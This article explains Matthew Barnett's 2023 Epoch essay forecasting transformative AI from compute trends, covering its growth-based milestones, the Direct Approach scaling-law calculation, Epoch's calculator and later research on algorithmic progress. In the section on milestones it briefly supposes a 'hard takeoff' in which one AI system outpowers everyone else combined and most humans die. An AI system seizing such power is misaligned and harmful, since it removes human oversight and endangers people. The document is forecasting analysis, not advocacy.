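# Matthew Barnett's 2023 essay "A compute-based framework for thinking about the future of AI"

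## What does the essay claim, and why does it measure AI by economic growth?

*A compute-based framework for thinking about the future of AI* is a 2023 essay by Matthew Barnett, then a researcher at Epoch (now Epoch AI), an organisation that studies trends in artificial intelligence. Barnett argues that the supply of computing power is the biggest influence on the pace of AI progress, and that tracking this supply gives a rough forecast of when AI will transform the world economy. He posted the essay on the Effective Altruism Forum on 31 May 2023, and it is also on Epoch's website.

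Epoch AI's early work was largely measurement. Before the essay appeared, the organisation had compiled the training compute of more than 120 machine learning systems going back to 1952, traced the price-performance of 470 graphics processors, and projected how long the stock of training data would last. Barnett's essay, which puts computing power at the centre of AI's future, fits that record and perhaps owes something to it. Barnett had also had a recent forecasting failure. In *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines*, he and Tamay Besiroglu, also of Epoch, had offered to bet against the idea that extremely dangerous AI might be three to seven years away. He conceded on 16 March 2023, eleven weeks before the essay came out.

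### Compute and how to count it

Compute is the amount of calculation used to train or run an AI system. Researchers count it in FLOP, which are arithmetic operations such as an addition or a multiplication, and measure a chip's speed in FLOP per second. Training runs use so many FLOP that people compare them by orders of magnitude, meaning factors of ten. Barnett, citing Epoch's data, put the largest training run of 2017 at about 3 × 10^23 FLOP and the largest of 2023 at about 2 × 10^25, a rise of a little under two orders of magnitude.

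Better methods also let developers reach the same performance with less compute, which Epoch's researchers call algorithmic progress. Effective compute combines physical compute with algorithmic progress. In Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model*, an online calculator that accompanies the essay, "effective FLOP" is the physical FLOP that a given performance would have required if algorithms had never improved. One reader of the essay estimated that OpenAI's language model GPT-4 used about two orders of magnitude more physical compute than its predecessor GPT-3. Barnett replied that the gap in effective compute was plausibly nearer three orders of magnitude, which would mean that better methods had contributed another factor of ten.

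A scaling law is a formula that predicts a model's error from its size and the amount of data it is trained on. Researchers train models that vary in both, measure each one's error, and fit the formula to the results. They can then use it to predict the error of a larger model before anyone trains it.

### Three claims, and whose they are

Barnett makes three claims. The first is that AI's main effect will be to automate labour, which will probably set off a "productivity explosion" later this century. The second is that the availability of useful compute matters more to AI progress than any other factor, and will continue to for the foreseeable future. The third is that AI's performance on broad, important measures is likely to become fairly predictable, at least over short periods. Barnett does not present these ideas as new, but he wanted one article that defended them together. Combined,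 they give a method for forecasting automation by tracking compute, with the predictability of AI performance as the reason to trust the link between the two. Using this method and a scaling-law argument he named the Direct Approach, he estimates a 47% chance of transformative AI before 2043.

By 2023, researchers had reported "emergent abilities", skills that small models lack and larger ones abruptly have, which raised doubts about whether AI progress is predictable. Barnett answers that abrupt jumps mostly occur on all-or-nothing tasks. His example is the middle-square algorithm, an old method for producing random-looking numbers, where a model can predict the next number perfectly once it has learned the algorithm but not before. He argues that scientific reasoning comes in degrees, and that economically valuable work bundles many tasks, so jumps on single tasks should average out. He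 cites his colleague David Owen, who found that average scores on two wide collections of test questions, BIG-bench and MMLU, rose smoothly with scale. A later Epoch AI study of language models across five orders of magnitude of compute concluded that extrapolating from compute is a promising way to forecast capabilities. Smooth average test scores don't establish that automation will also be smooth, and Barnett admits that nobody had data on how AI was improving at the vast majority of tasks in the economy.

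Barnett presents some of the essay's views as shared at Epoch and others as his own. He describes the framework as the perspective that Epoch's researchers find most illuminating, and he thanks seven colleagues by name, including Jaime Sevilla, whom Filan (2024) introduces as Epoch's director in *Jaime Sevilla on Forecasting AI*. He writes "we" when he doubts that a single AI system will suddenly outstrip the rest of the world and when, "overgeneralizing a bit", he calls performance predictable. He switches to "I" for his timelines, under a heading that calls them personal. In his replies to readers, he separates his views from Epoch's more firmly. When one reader urged Epoch to build its projections around the dangerous possibilities, Barnett answered that he could speak only for himself. He told another that Epoch's interactive calculator did not present his own view.

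Epoch AI labels the essay a "viewpoint", as distinct from a "report" or "paper". Barnett's colleagues probably shared the framework in outline, but the probabilities seem to be his own. According to the secondhand *Summary of Epoch's AI timelines podcast*, Barnett later gave a median of 10 to 15 years until economic growth passes 5%, while his Epoch colleague Ege Erdil gave 30 to 35 years or more.

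### Why growth is the yardstick

Forecasters of AI usually try to predict the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), software that can do or learn everything a human can. Barnett finds this target vague because it doesn't specify whether the system must beat every human, the top tenth, or the median person. He also doubts that AGI's arrival is the moment that matters, because a set of narrow programs might transform the economy before any single general system exists, a possibility he takes from the researcher Eric Drexler. So he judges when AI has arrived by its effects on the world, and he looks for those effects in the economy because automating labour gives companies their direct financial reason to develop AI. He kept this emphasis in an April 2025 post titled "Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D".

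The definition adapts earlier ones by Holden Karnofsky and Ajeya Cotra, who had also defined transformative AI (TAI) by its consequences. In the essay, the year of TAI is the first year after 2022 in which any one of these things happens:

- gross world product, the total output of the world economy, exceeds 130% of its previous yearly peak;
- world primary energy consumption exceeds 130% of its previous yearly peak;
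- fewer than one billion biological humans remain alive.

The output milestone expresses the main thesis. The world economy has lately grown by roughly 3% a year, which doubles it in a little over two decades; at 30% a year it would double in under three years. Because the milestone compares output with its previous peak, an ordinary rebound after a slump doesn't count. Barnett added the energy milestone in case AI transforms the world but the output statistics don't show it, for instance because statisticians mismeasure GDP badly. The population milestone covers a catastrophe without an economic boom. He had in mind the "hard takeoff" that Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nick Bostrom describe, in which one AI system becomes more powerful than everyone else combined, and he thought it would be hard to deny that such an AI was transformative.

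As worded, none of the milestones requires AI to be the cause, so a nuclear war that killed most of humanity would count as the arrival of TAI. This is a minor flaw, since Barnett's explanation makes clear that he means changes caused by AI. The essay also distinguishes AGI from TAI, but Epoch AI's own *The future of AI*, the page that introduces its forecasting work in 2026, treats the two terms as names that people give to the same threshold.

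### From automation to explosive growth

Barnett takes the productivity explosion hypothesis from a 2021 report by Tom Davidson. The hypothesis is that if AI can automate most of the important tasks in the economy, growth will rise to at least ten times its current rate. Barnett thinks this follows from fairly standard growth theory once AI can substitute for human workers.

In an economy where nobody invents anything, doubling the workers, tools, buildings and roads doubles output. If workers also come up with ideas, doubling these inputs more than doubles output, because twice as many workers produce more new ideas and all of them can use one another's. Economists often credit Paul Romer with the insight that any number of people can use an idea at once. Barnett's example is the chain rule in calculus, which one person can use without leaving any less of it for others. He thinks the effect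 stays large even if new ideas get much harder to find over time.

Society can reinvest the extra output in more inputs. In the semi-endogenous growth model, the version of the theory Barnett uses, a growing population therefore makes growth accelerate in the long run. He finds the model credible because it explains both the acceleration of economic growth over human history and the mid-20th-century slowdown. By then, economic growth no longer led to population growth. Fertility fell, and output growth eventually fell with it.

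AI would restore the link. Factories can produce computing hardware much faster than parents can raise children, and copying software is very cheap. A population of AI workers could therefore grow quickly while also improving AI. Barnett adds that people might coordinate to slow the process, and that physical bottlenecks would eventually halt the acceleration, though perhaps only at a growth rate far above anything familiar. He later commented under the essay that a paper by Erdil and Besiroglu had made him somewhat more skeptical that TAI would arrive this century.

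The essay also contains a cruder version of the argument, without any innovation. Joseph Carlsmith had estimated in 2020 that the human brain performs the equivalent of about 10^15 FLOP per second. Barnett puts the 2023 price of compute at roughly 4 × 10^17 FLOP per dollar. Suppose that someone wrote software as economically useful as the brain, operation for operation. Then one dollar buys

4 × 10^17 FLOP ÷ 10^15 FLOP per second = 400 seconds

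of brain-equivalent work. An hour has 3,600 seconds, so an hour of such work costs $9. At that price the number of workers can grow as fast as manufacturers can make hardware. If society reinvested about 45% of its output in new hardware, Barnett writes, growth would exceed 30% a year, with no new ideas and no fall in the price of compute. If compute gets cheaper, the conclusion only gets stronger.

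Barnett does not explain how he got the 45%, which must depend on how long the hardware lasts and how much output each added worker yields. The share is also very high, since investment of all kinds now takes up roughly a quarter of world output. The $9 is uncertain too, because it is proportional to the estimate for the brain. In the comments, Barnett said that different ways of estimating the cost of running a human-level AI generally agree to within two orders of magnitude. That is close agreement for this subject, but an increase of that size would raise the $9 to $900.

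### The step from a capable AI to growth

The growth argument describes what happens once AI can replace human workers across the economy. Barnett derives his dates from a separate calculation of when developers will have enough compute to train such an AI. One commenter on the forum called the gap between the two "a giant missing link", because training an AGI does not by itself raise world output or energy use by 30%. The commenter thought it quite likely that the first AGI would be very expensive to use, superhuman in some respects and subhuman in others, and that it might need years or decades of improvement to reach any of Barnett's milestones. To this commenter, Barnett seemed to give this step a probability of 100% without arguing for it. Another commenter similarly noted that the quantities Barnett uses to derive his dates include nothing that would convert the others into economic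 growth.

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders develop the objection at greater length in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023). They define transformative AGI as AI that can perform nearly all valuable tasks at human cost or less. They stress that neither an expensive superhuman AGI nor a cheap one with uneven abilities would qualify. They then break the outcome into steps that must all succeed, which brings their estimate of its probability by 2043 below 1%.

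Barnett conceded that he had neglected to discuss the matter, but said his probabilities already allowed for it. He had deliberately given them a decades-long tail to cover delays from high costs, regulation, fine-tuning and safety evaluation. Readers cannot check this answer because he does not say how much of the tail he assigns to each delay.

Barnett pointed out that a brain-equivalent AI running at 10^15 FLOP per second would already cost about as much as a human worker at 2023 hardware prices, and he expected the actual cost to be lower. Much of the economy needs no robots, so the relevant comparison may be the cerebral cortex alone, which uses perhaps a fifth of the whole brain's compute. The brain may also be undertrained for its size, because evolution penalises a long childhood, and so may be 2 to 10 times larger than it needs to be. Together, these two adjustments would reduce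 a cost of $9 an hour to between 18 and 90 cents. Barnett also expected the cost of running models to grow at only about half the rate of the cost of training them. He thought, with less confidence, that engineers have more ways to reduce running costs than evolution had.

These points address AI that is too expensive, but do little to address AI whose abilities are uneven. Unevenness looks like the harder half of the objection, because if a cheap AI worker cannot do a third of a job, someone else still has to do that part. Barnett comes closest to a reply in an exchange with a different commenter, where he predicted that general-purpose models, once big enough, could be cheaply fine-tuned into competent workers for nearly any task, so automation would reach almost all fields at once. He granted that progress might instead stay narrow, as most past innovation had, and gave this as another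 reason for the long tail.

AI capabilities have remained uneven. In November 2026, Epoch AI tested six models, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, on real tasks from its own work. None met the standard Epoch sets for an employee, not even the two that lead its index of AI capabilities.

Two of the milestones have since become the terms of a bet between Barnett and Ted Sanders. Bet On It's *Explosive Growth Bet* reproduces their agreement, which depends on whether world output or energy consumption passes 130% of its previous peak by 1 January 2043. Others have also bet on the underlying question. Marginal Revolution's *A Big Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) gives the terms of an August 2026 bet in which William MacAskill and two others staked $60,000 on fast growth against $240,000 from Benjamin Moll and Andrew Ho. Those odds imply a 20% probability of fast growth, and the blogger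 who reported the bet would side with Moll.

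## How does the essay get from compute to a date?

Barnett first argues that compute predicts how well AI systems perform. He then estimates how much compute would produce a system good enough to transform the economy, and works out when developers will be able to afford it.

### Does compute predict performance?

Barnett's main evidence is David Owen's study of test scores. Owen used scaling laws to estimate each model's error on ordinary text, then tried to reproduce its known test scores from that estimate. Earlier attempts had mostly relied on model size and ignored the amount of training data. Owen's method worked adequately for most of the tasks he considered.

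The dispute over emergent abilities is partly about scoring. In 2023 Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues argued that many of the reported jumps come from all-or-nothing metrics. Suppose a problem takes ten steps and a model must get every one right. If its reliability on a single step rises from 50% to 80% to 95%, its success on the whole problem goes from 0.1% to 11% to 60%. Barnett uses a case like this to illustrate the researcher Jason Wei's suggestion that forecasters could track a smoother quantity (here, single-step reliability) to predict when the abrupt one will rise sharply. But better metrics remove only some of the irregularity, according to *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026). In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) reanalysed existing data on individual tasks and found a close fit to a linear scaling trend in only 39% of cases.

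A later result supports a more limited version of Barnett's claim. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, used scores from thousands of models on six benchmarks. For each benchmark, they fitted a curve to one period's models so that 98% of scores at a given amount of training compute fell below it, then checked the curve against the next period's models. On four benchmarks, the share of newer models under the old curve stayed within two percentage points of 98%. On competition mathematics, newer models kept scoring above it. Compute therefore seems to predict the best attainable score well where training methods are stable, and less well where they are improving fast.

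These tests also extrapolate only a short way. In *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025) predicted accuracy on twelve benchmarks with an average error of about two percentage points, for training runs up to 6.7 times larger than those they had fitted. Barnett has to extrapolate by a factor of more than a billion.

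### Indistinguishability as a test of competence

Barnett lacked data on most economic tasks, so he used a theoretical method, the Direct Approach, which derives a compute requirement from a scaling law. He offers it as a complement to Ajeya Cotra's "biological anchors" model, which estimates the requirement by comparison with brains and evolution.

Barnett and Besiroglu (2023) give the full derivation in their report *Scaling transformative autoregressive models*. Its basic premise is that indistinguishability implies competence. If experts cannot tell a model's mathematics papers from those of human mathematicians, the model must be at least as competent as the mathematicians, because any defect would let the experts identify its papers. The converse is false, since a program can play superb Go in a style no human would use.

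To make the premise measurable, Barnett and Besiroglu define k-performance as the average number of samples a judge needs to reliably distinguish a model's output from a human expert's. In chess, a sample might be one move. If a grandmaster needs 250 moves to identify the machine, and nearly all games end sooner, the machine probably plays at about grandmaster level. In text, a sample is a token, which is a word or part of a word.

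The scaling law comes from Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind, who trained more than 400 language models in 2022 and fitted this formula to the results:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) and D is the number of training tokens. A, B, α and β are fitted constants. L is the model's loss, which falls as the model assigns more probability to the token that actually comes next. The loss never falls below E, however large N and D become. The other two terms make up the reducible loss, which shrinks as developers use bigger models and more data.

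Information theory splits the loss in a similar way. A model's average loss on human text equals the entropy of that text (its inherent unpredictability) plus the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the model's probabilities differ from the true ones. Barnett and Besiroglu identify E with the entropy and the reducible loss with the KL divergence. The KL divergence also determines how fast a judge can tell the model's text from human text.

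Imagine an ideal judge who knows both sets of probabilities and starts out undecided. Each new token shifts the logarithm of the judge's odds. When a human wrote the text, the average shift is towards the right answer, and its size is the KL divergence. The judge stops at 90% confidence, which is odds of 9 to 1, or 2.197 in natural logarithms. Nine times in ten the judge stops at the right answer, and one time in ten at the wrong one, so the average distance travelled towards the right answer is

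0.9 × 2.197 − 0.1 × 2.197 = 1.758.

Dividing this distance by the average shift per token gives the expected number of tokens, 1.758 ÷ KL divergence.

Human judges are slower. Barnett and Besiroglu assume that a person needs some constant multiple of the ideal judge's tokens, which they call the slowdown factor, S. The result is

k = S × 1.758 ÷ reducible loss.

### A worked case

Suppose that transforming the economy takes a model that can pass for a human expert over 10,000 tokens, somewhat more than an average scientific paper, and that S is 50. The reducible loss must then fall to 50 × 1.758 ÷ 10,000, or about 0.0088 nats per token. (A nat is the unit of information that goes with natural logarithms.)

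Hoffmann and colleagues published A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. Training takes about 6 × N × D FLOP. The cheapest way to reach the target makes α × A/N^α equal to β × B/D^β, so the parameter term must be about 0.0040 and the data term about 0.0048. Solving each for its unknown gives N ≈ 5.4 × 10^14 parameters and D ≈ 4.1 × 10^17 tokens, and therefore

6 × 5.4 × 10^14 × 4.1 × 10^17 ≈ 1.3 × 10^33 FLOP.

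The scale can be checked against Chinchilla, the model that Hoffmann and colleagues built using their results. For its 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens, the same formula gives a reducible loss of about 0.25 nats. A human judge with a slowdown of 50 would then need about 360 tokens, or a few paragraphs, to tell its text from a human's, which seems believable. The hypothetical model's reducible loss has to be 28 times smaller, which takes about 8,000 times the parameters and 290,000 times the data.

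Small changes in the assumptions greatly change the compute requirement, which is inversely proportional to the reducible loss raised to the power 1/0.34 + 1/0.28, or about 6.5. Making k ten times larger, or S ten times smaller, therefore raises the requirement by about 6.5 orders of magnitude.

Both numbers came from polls of Epoch AI's staff. The poll on k, for Epoch's interactive calculator, gave an 80% interval of 2,000 to 222,000 tokens, which the staff anchored to the length of a scientific paper. The poll on S gave a median of 53, with 15th and 85th percentiles of about 10 and 290. If k and S are independent, these estimates imply an 80% interval for compute about 18 orders of magnitude wide. Barnett and Besiroglu criticise Cotra's model for a range of more than 20 orders of magnitude, but the width of their own range is hardly an improvement.

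The researchers plan an experiment that could narrow the estimate of the slowdown factor. Volunteers would reveal a text one word at a time and stop when they were 90% sure whether a human or a model had written it. The researchers would then compare the volunteers' speed with the ideal judge's. Choosing k would remain harder, because it requires judging which tasks matter and how long a stretch of good reasoning they demand.

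### Objections to the method

The forecaster Nuño Sempere, in his *Review of Epoch's Scaling transformative autoregressive models*, called the approach elegant and recommended publication, but he disliked several of its assumptions. He noted that the scaling law has four free parameters in addition to E, which gives it a lot of freedom to fit past data. He expected most of the uncertainty to be about whether the law will continue to hold.

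Sempere was also irritated by the slowdown factor. A judge who always updated too slowly could notice this and correct for it, so he thought it more likely that people sometimes misread evidence and update in the wrong direction. Barnett and Besiroglu partly answer this objection in their report by describing a second kind of judge, who notices only a fraction of the evidence but updates correctly on it, and so has no bias to correct. They show that the expected results are the same for both judges. Neither version covers people who misread the evidence they notice.

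Sempere also worried about rare blunders. The derivation assumes that the judge stops almost exactly at the confidence threshold, but a model might write nearly perfect text for pages and then make one glaring mistake, like the malformed hands in AI-generated pictures. That mistake would push the judge's confidence far past the threshold. He expected this to introduce little error.

Barnett was less sure about ergodicity, the assumption that a long enough sample of text reveals the statistics of the whole. Texts containing new scientific discoveries might violate it. A reader of his original post similarly argued that important papers go beyond all earlier ones, so the formula might measure only the ability to restate what is already known. Barnett replied that language models could already write novel poetry, but that is weak evidence about whether they can produce novel science.

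Treating E as the entropy of text is fragile too. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated E by extrapolation, and a later estimate has a standard error of 0.03 nats, more than three times the gap of 0.0088 that the worked case requires. If the true entropy were 0.01 nats below E, a model that followed the law would never get close enough to it, whatever the model's size. The law also describes general internet text, and Barnett suggested adding perhaps two orders of magnitude to allow for harder material such as science.

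Even if every assumption holds, the result is only an upper bound, because there may be a way to build transformative AI (TAI) that takes less compute than imitating people token by token. One commenter on the essay thought imitation "really inefficient" and considered four orders of magnitude beyond GPT-4 a reasonable guess for TAI. Sempere summed up the output as a conditional forecast of an upper bound. When Barnett first posted the method, he wrote that the most likely outcome was that it would end up useless for forecasting TAI.

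The scaling law itself also turned out to contain an error. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed 240 of Hoffmann's data points from a published chart and found that the published formula fitted them badly. Barnett was one of the four authors. Part of the trouble was rounding, and the rest arose because Hoffmann's fitting program had stopped too early, which Hoffmann's team confirmed. The corrected formula is

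L = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658.

With these values, the worked example needs about 6 × 10^30 FLOP, roughly 200 times less than before. Most of the reduction comes from data, which falls from 4 × 10^17 tokens to about 3.5 × 10^15. Rounding accounts for only a factor of about two.

Besiroglu and colleagues acknowledged that Epoch's own upper bound had relied on the faulty values. When outside analysts reran the report's notebook with the corrected values, the median requirement dropped from about 10^36 to 10^34 FLOP, and the median date for TAI moved from 2054 to 2044. Epoch had switched off the calculator's interactive controls a month before the correction, and the page still lists the old exponents.

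### From a requirement to a year

The calculator combines the requirement with three trends. In any year, TAI counts as achievable if

dollars spent on the largest training run × FLOP per dollar × algorithmic gain since 2023 > FLOP required.

The first two factors give physical compute, and the third converts it into effective compute. The program draws a value for each uncertain quantity, projects effective compute year by year, and repeats this many times. The chance of TAI by a given year is the share of runs in which effective compute has crossed the threshold by then.

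Because the Direct Approach gives an upper bound on the compute needed for TAI, Epoch lowers its estimates. It moves each one two-sevenths of the way towards 10^25 FLOP, measured in orders of magnitude, so 10^35 becomes about 10^32. The largest training run at the time used roughly 10^25 FLOP. Epoch also shifts some probability away from values near 10^25, because runs of that size had not produced TAI.

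Epoch put the cost of the largest training run of 2023 at $61 million. At 4 × 10^17 FLOP per dollar, this buys 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP, which is 6.6 orders of magnitude short of 10^32. By default, spending grows by 146% to 246% a year, nearly tripling and adding almost half an order of magnitude annually. Algorithmic progress adds about 0.4, before adjusting for the fact that this figure comes from image-recognition systems rather than language models. If hardware improves by 30% a year, it adds another 0.1. Together, these add about one order of magnitude a year, so the total reaches 10^32 FLOP around 2030.

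Because spending can't triple every year forever, Epoch caps the cost of a single training run at a share of world output, with an 80% interval of 0.0137% to 1.46%. The middle of that range is roughly $165 billion, which a budget that starts at $61 million and triples every year would reach in about seven years. After that, spending can grow only as fast as the world economy. This is why the median is 2029 but the 90th percentile is 2084. If the compute requirement is low enough to meet before spending reaches the cap, TAI comes soon, and otherwise it may take decades.

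The outputs also depend on Epoch's later revisions. In October 2023, Epoch raised the growth rate of spending from 34% to 91% a year because it had decided to follow the trend for all significant training runs, not just the largest. This more than doubled the rate in orders of magnitude per year.

Barnett considered the calculator conservative because it extends past trends and leaves out any acceleration caused by AI. To show how much this might matter, he cites a 2023 model by Tom Davidson in which partial automation speeds up further progress. In that model, full automation arrives around 2040 on the default settings, but in 2053 if the effects of partial automation are switched off.

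### Barnett's own forecast

Barnett centred his own estimate of the compute needed for transformative AI (TAI) on 10^32 FLOP using 2023 algorithms, with a standard deviation of about three orders of magnitude. He defined this requirement as the size of the largest training run in the year before TAI, if nobody acts to delay it. He thought reaching it would take about 2.3 more jumps in effective compute like the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4. The final version on Epoch AI's website gives a median arrival year of 2045, a most likely year of 2029 and a 47% chance of TAI before 2043.

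| | Calculator's default output | Barnett's forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of TAI by 2030 | 57% | 18% |
| Chance of TAI by 2050 | 85% | 54% |
| Chance of TAI by 2100 | 91% | 78% |
| Median year | 2029 | 2045 |

The two columns give dates for different events. In the calculator, TAI arrives as soon as developers have enough effective compute to train it. Barnett's dates are for when one of his world-scale milestones occurs, such as a 30% jump in output.

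He also allowed for delays that the calculator leaves out. Without substantial regulation, coordinated slowdown, great-power war or global depression, he expected TAI within about 15 years, by 2038. Adding those risks, and the chance that his whole model was wrong, moved the median to 2045 and produced the long tail. Robotics had already made him more cautious, because most labour has a physical component and general-purpose robots had made little impressive progress. When he entered 10^33 FLOP with 2022 algorithms into Davidson's model, it predicted 30% growth in about 2032, and he added roughly four years for robots. Barnett drew the final curve, including the 47%, by judgement rather than from a formula, using the sliders on the forecasting site Metaculus.

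Barnett raised the early part of the curve twice after publication. He first put the chance of TAI before 2030 at 2%. A commenter pointed out that Davidson's model, with an aggressive requirement centred on 10^31 FLOP, gave about 28%. Barnett answered that Davidson's figure assumed no regulation, war or other delay. The commenter put the chance of no significant delay at 20% or more, which would still give at least 5.6%. Barnett agreed that he should have said something like 3% to 6%, and changed the figure to 5%. He later raised it to 18%.

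He explained that most of the change came from the drawing tool, although he had also become more optimistic about how fast chip production could grow. He wanted a curve that stayed near zero until 2027 and then rose steeply, but the sliders couldn't produce one. His first version kept the early years low and so gave too little probability to 2027–2035. The final version corrects this by putting what he called "an unrealistically high probability" on the years before 2027. In the essay's text, he still puts the chance of TAI within four years at about 1%, so the 18% probably overstates how likely he thought TAI was before 2030.

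## Does the essay neglect algorithms and data?

Barnett's Epoch AI essay discusses both algorithms and data but ranks them below compute. He argues that data probably won't run short, and that progress in algorithms may itself result from better hardware. The claim about algorithms is important because, in Epoch's calculator, algorithmic progress contributes nearly as much growth as rising budgets do.

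### Why algorithms might follow hardware

The calculator's figure for algorithms, 0.4 orders of magnitude a year, comes from research on ImageNet, a standard test of image recognition. In *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2022) found that better algorithms had contributed roughly as much as extra compute to progress on ImageNet, and estimated that the compute needed for a given score halved about every nine months. Barnett suspected this estimate overstates general algorithmic progress, since some of the gains come from tricks that help only on ImageNet.

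He noticed the same rough parity between algorithms and hardware in other fields. It holds for chess engines, for SAT solvers (programs that look for a way to satisfy a set of logical conditions), and for the mixed-integer solvers that companies use for problems such as scheduling. To explain the coincidence, he considers three possible sources of algorithmic progress:

- theoretical insights that researchers can put to use at once;
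- insights that pay off only at scale, so nobody adopts them until hardware is fast enough;
- experiments with many candidate algorithms, which take a lot of compute.

If algorithmic progress came mainly from theoretical insight, there would be no particular reason for it to keep pace with chips. The other two sources would link algorithms to chips, because faster hardware makes dormant ideas usable and allows more experiments. Barnett therefore leans towards the view that hardware drives both, though he recommends holding it "only tentatively".

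Barnett disagreed with a reader who suggested that a sudden jump in compute would yield a matching jump in algorithms "for free". He argued that experiments need compute of their own, and that a developer about to spend a fortune on one training run would choose a method already known to work.

A commenter on the forum proposed that some third factor drives both hardware and algorithms, such as how fast researchers learn from one another, economic growth or how fast people adopt new technology. The commenter also thought Barnett had understated the importance of theory, and compared AI to aviation. Inventors pursued heavier-than-air flight for centuries and achieved it soon after engines became powerful enough for their weight. Yet the Wright brothers beat rivals such as Samuel Langley, who had put engine power ahead of the theory of flight.

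Barnett agreed that AI needs both theory and compute, but he thought compute was the bottleneck in practice, because the theories behind deep learning are shallow and most progress comes from tinkering, scaling and writing more efficient code. He called it "somewhat plausible" that a common cause drives progress in both hardware and software, but asked why other technologies that shared the cause hadn't improved as fast as computers. This is a good reply to broad causes such as economic growth, but it is weaker against narrow ones. For instance, money and talent flowing into computing would speed up both chips and software without speeding up other industries.

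Another reader was uneasy about the notion of algorithmic progress. If a new algorithm scales better than the old one, its advantage depends on the size of the problem, so no single number describes it. This dependence on size turned out to matter a great deal for language models.

### Gains that grow with compute

In 2024 Anson Ho and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated algorithmic progress from the results of 231 language models. They found that the compute needed for a given performance had halved about every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 14 months. They attributed 60–95% of the improvement in performance to more compute and training data, and 5–40% to new algorithms. This fits Barnett's ranking, but Ho's team warned that compute and algorithms had improved at the same time, which makes their contributions hard to separate.

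In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues at MIT tried to find the algorithms that made training an estimated 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. They changed one component at a time in a small Transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, to measure how much compute each improvement saved. Most reduced compute by less than a factor of two. Together with the switch to the Transformer itself, the improvements cut compute by a factor of 7.9, well short of the 21.7 expected from multiplying the separate gains.

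Gundlach's team then tested whether the gains grow with scale. Before 2017, the standard network for language was the LSTM, which reads text one token at a time. The team trained LSTMs with up to 20.5 million parameters and Transformers with up to 29 million, and compared how quickly each improved with compute. The Transformer needed about an eighth of the LSTM's compute to reach an easy target, and about a twenty-ninth to reach a harder one. The team also trained a Transformer without the main refinements made since 2017. It improved with compute at nearly the same rate as the modern version, so those refinements seem to reduce the compute needed by about the same factor at any scale.

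The Transformer is thus a scale-dependent innovation, meaning that its efficiency gain grows with training compute. Gundlach and colleagues identify one other, a correction to how developers divide compute between model size and data. In 2020, researchers at OpenAI recommended putting most extra compute into larger models. Hoffmann's team showed in 2022 that data should grow as fast as model size, and that the older advice becomes less efficient as training runs grow. Gundlach's team calculated the gain from this correction using the published formulas, assuming that developers had followed the older advice.

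Extrapolated to the compute of 2023, the Transformer is worth a factor of 352, the corrected budget 3.7 and everything else 2.6:

352 × 3.7 × 2.6 ≈ 3,400.

The two scale-dependent innovations make up 88% of the total, measured in logarithms because the factors multiply. A developer training with only 10^16 FLOP would have gained perhaps a factor of 20 over the same period.

The extrapolation is the weak point, because the LSTM runs used less than about 10^17 FLOP and the 2023 figure is for 1.3 × 10^22, five orders of magnitude larger. Gundlach and colleagues varied the measured difference between the two scaling trends by 25% either way and still found that the scale-dependent innovations accounted for most of the gain, but this doesn't rule out the trends bending at larger scales. Few researchers have worked on scaling LSTMs, so better tuning might also narrow the gap between the trends.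 The reconstruction also still falls short of the original 22,000 by a factor of 6.5.

Even so, the experiment is the best support so far for Barnett's theory. The mechanism differs a little from the one he described, because developers adopted the Transformer early and its advantage then grew as they added compute. His point about experiments also has some support, since Hoffmann's team needed many expensive training runs to discover the budgeting mistake. Neither finding explains why chess engines and solvers improved in step with hardware, so a common cause remains possible there.

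Epoch's calculator projects algorithmic progress as a separate trend. But if algorithms improve largely because training runs grow, that progress should slow once spending reaches its cap, and the dates in the forecast's long tail would move later.

### How fast is software improving?

In a 2026 newsletter for Epoch AI, Ho reviewed published estimates of software progress, which includes better data as well as better algorithms. The estimates range from 1.1× to 300× a year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) puts 179 models and 38 benchmarks on a single scale of capability, and its main method gives about 6× a year. Ho's best guess is 10× a year, with an 80% interval of 2× to 50×. He includes post-training, the later stages in which developers turn a general text predictor into a useful assistant or reasoner.

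A tenfold yearly gain from software is one order of magnitude a year, compared with 0.4 in the calculator. The training compute of notable models has grown by a factor of about 4.1 a year, or 0.6 orders of magnitude. Software therefore appears to contribute more than compute now, which would reverse Barnett's ranking.

Ho is skeptical of the figure of tenfold a year. At that rate, efficiency would have risen about a millionfold in the almost six years between GPT-2 and the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, yet their designs aren't that different. He thinks the explanation is partly better data and partly gains that depend on scale. The scale-dependent gains are hard to count against Barnett, since developers get them only by buying more compute.

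Steven Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, thinks even the eight-month halving time is mostly an artefact of Epoch's method. Suppose the Transformer beats the LSTM by some factor at the scale of 2018 and by ten times that factor at the scale of 2025. Epoch's method would register a tenfold gain even if nobody had improved the algorithm in between. Byrnes guesses, drawing on an earlier version of Gundlach's paper, that improvements to the core learning algorithm beyond a well-tuned Transformer have added less than a tenfold gain since 2018, or about 30% a year.

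Byrnes checks this against nanochat, a small model that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks. Training it costs $73, compared with about $43,000 for GPT-2 in 2019. He splits the 600-fold saving into a factor of 6 from cheaper hardware, 5 from learning algorithms, 2.5 from engineering for particular machines and 8 from better data. These factors are guesses, so the fact that they multiply to the right total shows only that his account is possible. He also admits he has no experience training language models.

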